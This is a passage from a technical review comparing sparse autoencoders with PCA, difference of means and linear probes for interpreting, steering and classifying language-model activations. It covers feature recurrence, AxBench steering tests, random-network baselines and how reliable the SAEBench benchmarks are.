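| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU outside PC1 | Top 50 features that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, PC1 removed |
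|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.14 | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.23 | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.26 | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.33 | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.22 | 92.0% | 94.5% |

(The FVU column is for the standard autoencoder on new text.)

Removing PC1 also lowered the error in the remaining directions, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. In Qwen, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions 44% less than it did without removing PC1.

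An even simpler fix for an existing autoencoder is to leave features with a noticeable component along PC1 out of the importance ranking. This excludes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur.

The corrected rankings give somewhat better features for changing a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. With the standard ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With PC1 removed, they worked 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, they worked about 64% of the time with either ranking.

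These problems don't affect every autoencoder. Several public collections, including Google's Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models, have nearly the same FVU with and without PC1. Rescaling each activation before training largely prevents the problem in OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2. Removing PC1 makes only the most important features reproducible, and between a third and just over half of the features in the whole dictionary still don't recur.

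### Detecting and steering a named concept

Accurate reconstruction is only useful if the directions also help with other tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they help to detect and steer particular concepts, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each should have an autoencoder feature.

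For each concept, language models wrote 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. The difference of means and the other supervised methods learned one direction from these 144 texts. The autoencoder needed no such texts because it already had a matching feature.

In the detection test, each method scores every token, and a text's score is its highest token score. Some texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. The difference of means was among the best methods on this test, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

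To test steering, the researchers changed the models' activations along the direction while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0. A vector that makes the model repeat "bridge" endlessly therefore scores 0, even though the answer includes the concept.

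Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which trains the model's weights further. The difference of means again did better than sparse autoencoders but didn't come close to prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only activation-based method that came close. It trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

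AxBench also includes two versions of PCA, but neither is a strong test of what PCA can do. The first computes PC1 from the texts that express the concept, after subtracting their mean. This subtraction removes whatever all tokens express equally, so the concept can only show up in PC1 if its strength varies across tokens, and varies more than everything else. The second version applies PCA to differences between random pairs of activations, many of which don't contrast the concept. In the earlier example with true and false statements, even pairs that did contrast truth turned the top component by 39 degrees when they also differed in length.

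AxBench may also have been unfair to autoencoders, because if the description of a feature is wrong, it tests that feature on a concept the feature doesn't represent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore chose features using human labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features in Gemma 2 that are active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They dropped features that hardly affect the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

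With this selection, the autoencoder features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, did in AxBench, though prompting was still better. So Wu and colleagues' results probably underestimate what the best autoencoder features can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts along with the features, so their result shows only that some features steer well. A researcher usually starts with a concept and can't exchange it for one with a better feature. The method also uses labels, which removes one advantage autoencoders have over the difference of means.

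The choice of features matters partly because features that are easy to describe aren't necessarily good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well they steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the better-described features also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token raised steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. The high interpretability scores from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of whether a feature is useful for steering.

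More recent results still favor direct differences. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, including CLaS-Bench, a benchmark in which researchers steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a particular language. The difference of means scored 84.5 on the model's activations and 42.3 on an autoencoder's coefficients. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the two scores come from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

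### Classifying texts

A classifier only has to predict a label, so the main alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe on the original activations. Because the autoencoder computes its coefficients from the activation, they can't contain any information about the label that the activation lacks, but they could make the existing information easier to use. If one feature already corresponds to the label, a probe on the coefficients has to learn little more than a threshold, and a few examples might be enough.

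*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder features outperform ordinary methods on 113 datasets. It concentrated on conditions in which the features should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

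A comparison between linear tools and sparse autoencoders can depend on how each probe handles a text with many tokens. Suppose the only sign that a review is negative is the word "refund" in the middle. A probe that uses only the activation at the last token can detect this sign only if the model has carried the information forward. A probe that takes the largest value of each autoencoder feature over all tokens has direct access to the features at "refund". If the second probe does better, the reason may be its access to every token rather than its use of an autoencoder.

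In 2025 Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported that classifiers based on autoencoder features did well on Gemma models against a baseline that used the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token's original activation. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this reduced the apparent advantage of autoencoders. They add that the stronger baseline can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both examined ways of combining tokens.

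In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in data unlike the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results don't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningless. A dictionary can contain a good feature for negative reviews and still be of no use to someone with enough labeled reviews to train a probe.

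### Random networks and random directions

A more serious doubt is whether the features reflect anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In several settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers.

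A transformer with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word. A description such as "the word 'bank'" then predicts the feature's values very well, even though the network has learned nothing about banks. A high score for a feature's description is therefore poor evidence that the feature is part of a learned computation. Comparison with an untrained network would also be useful for PCA, since components can reflect patterns that are already in the text. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made this comparison for their sentiment network.

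Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They first built artificial activations from known directions to check how many of those directions each of four types of autoencoder would recover. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 directions, about 20 of which were active at a time.

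When all directions were active equally often, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were active much more often than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequently active.

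PCA couldn't have come close to TopK on this test, because it returns at most 100 directions for 100-dimensional data, or 3% of the total. The experiment also shows that a dictionary can reconstruct the data well without finding the right directions. TopK did best here, but Delisle and Tan found that the most important features of TopK and two of the other types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, often failed to recur in models with a dominant PC1. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its artificial data had no massive activations.

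For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They restricted the autoencoder in three ways:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions and learns only when to use each of them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for deciding when each feature is active, and learns only the thresholds and the directions.

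The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests and could have learned a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction r that starts at right angles to a true feature f can therefore move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. This is a very strong match, since two random directions in a layer with 2,304 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The frozen decoder is a stricter test because its directions can't move.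 With a frozen encoder, the decoder directions can move freely, but the autoencoder can learn when each feature should be active only by adjusting its thresholds.

Even so, these results change how we should interpret the comparison with PCA. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that, in early layers, autoencoder features were far easier to describe than random directions. Their random directions had a value for nearly every token, whereas Korznikov's follow a rule that keeps each one inactive most of the time. The high scores may therefore depend more on sparse activity than on finding the right directions. Applying a high threshold to each principal component would be a simple test of how much sparse activity contributes.

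### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many comparisons between autoencoders use SAEBench, a collection of standard tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these tests. He first ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He then used the spread of the results to calculate how far apart two scores from single runs have to be before the difference is reliable.

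| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Classification, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a false association, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging only the intended probe, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests are the least reliable. In the first, called spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They delete the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In the second, targeted probe perturbation, they train a probe for each of several professions, delete the features that matter most to one probe, and check that the others still work.

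When these tests deleted 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoder trained. Taken literally, this would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial activations with known features, better autoencoders scored lower on the test for removing a false association when it deleted many features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test to evaluate autoencoders.

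The most reliable test was Kantamneni and colleagues' classification on 113 datasets, but even this test distinguished similar autoencoders poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would. Four of those seven measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

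By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between Korznikov's baselines and the trained autoencoders is small but probably real. The 0.03 gap in classification would be within the noise if the test used five datasets and one feature. Chanin's thresholds come from a single autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide for others.

Noise of this size matters mainly for choosing between autoencoders. It can't explain why PCA's reconstruction error in GPT-2 was more than twice as large as the autoencoders'. Reconstruction was also the least noisy measure in Chanin's experiments, but Korznikov's artificial data show that it is a poor guide to whether the features are the right ones.

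### Concepts nobody has named

AxBench and the classification studies all start from a concept the researchers already have in mind. *Position* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that negative results on such tasks don't count against using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. Someone auditing a hiring model, for example, may not know which properties of an application bias its decisions. Medical researchers may want to know what in a patient's notes predicts an outcome but have no list of candidates.

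The difference of means can't produce such a list, because someone has to sort the inputs into groups first. In AxBench, for example, the difference of means detected the concepts better than the autoencoders did, but the list of concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features.

However, this argument doesn't show that autoencoders are better than older unsupervised methods such as PCA and clustering, which don't need named concepts either. Elman found grammatical number and depth of embedding with PCA, and Lu and colleagues found that the main difference between hundreds of roles was how much they resembled the assistant. In both cases, the researchers chose inputs that varied in a limited number of ways. There are good reasons to expect PCA and clustering to do worse on a large and mixed collection of texts.

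Clustering usually puts each text in one group. Suppose job applications differ in ten independent yes-or-no properties, one of which biases the model. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so twenty groups will mix most of the properties, and 1,024 groups will split the applications with the biasing property across 512 of them. A method that gives each text several features could represent the same data with ten features. PCA also gives each text several scores, but a rare property may account for so little variance that it ends up in a component nobody examines.

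Autoencoders missed most of the rare directions in Korznikov's artificial data, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Features may also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which only 30% of features recurred, and a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues which found that the subspaces spanned by the features recur much more reliably than the features themselves.

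A fair comparison would run PCA, clustering and an autoencoder on the same texts and examine the same number of directions or groups from each. People would name each direction or group without knowing which method produced it, and researchers would test whether it predicts anything in new data. The reconstruction results don't settle the comparison, because a dictionary can rebuild activations well without containing the concept a researcher needs. The interpretability scores from 2023 are more relevant. Autoencoders scored higher than PCA in early layers, but the scores measured how easy a direction was to describe, not whether it revealed anything new.

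Instability does less harm in discovery than in a final explanation, because a researcher can check each candidate by other means. If a feature suggests that a hiring model responds to gaps in employment, for example, the researcher can write pairs of applications that differ only in such a gap and see whether the decision changes. To predict a known property such as this one, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe. They also recommend including directions computed directly from the activations when the aim is to control the output. They see a stronger case for a sparse autoencoder when researchers can reuse one detailed set of features for many questions, or when it has been shown to need fewer resources or be more precise than the alternatives.
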